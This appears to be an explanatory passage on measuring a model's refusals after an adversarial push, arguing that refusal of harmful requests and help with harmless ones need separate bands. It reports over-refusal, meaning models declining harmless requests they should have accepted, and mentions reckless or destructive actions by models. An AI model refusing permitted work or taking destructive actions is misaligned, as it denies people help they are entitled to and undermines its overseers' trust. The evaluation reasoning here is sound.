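Suppose a model normally refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 97% of harmless ones. After a push, it refuses all the harmful requests but answers only 40% of the harmless ones. A tester who used only harmful requests would record an improvement. A combined score could also hide the problem. If nine tenths of the test requests are harmful, the share handled correctly falls only from 95.2% to 94%. The baseline therefore needs separate bands for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, and the model should have to return to both.

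OpenAI says in its guidance on outside evaluations that refusals can make a result invalid by obscuring a model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that even without an adversarial push, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the requests it should have accepted.

A developer doesn't always have to choose between safety and usefulness. Opus 4.8 took fewer reckless or destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer harmless requests. Anthropic says Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single prompts and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. So it is reasonable to expect a model to be both safe and useful after it recovers.

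A model can have good reason to stay wary for a while, though. If someone has spent ten turns asking how to poison a relative, a model should hesitate over that person's next question about sleeping pills, as a pharmacist would. The helpfulness band should be based on requests that would be harmless from anyone, such as help with a tax form or a letter to a landlord.
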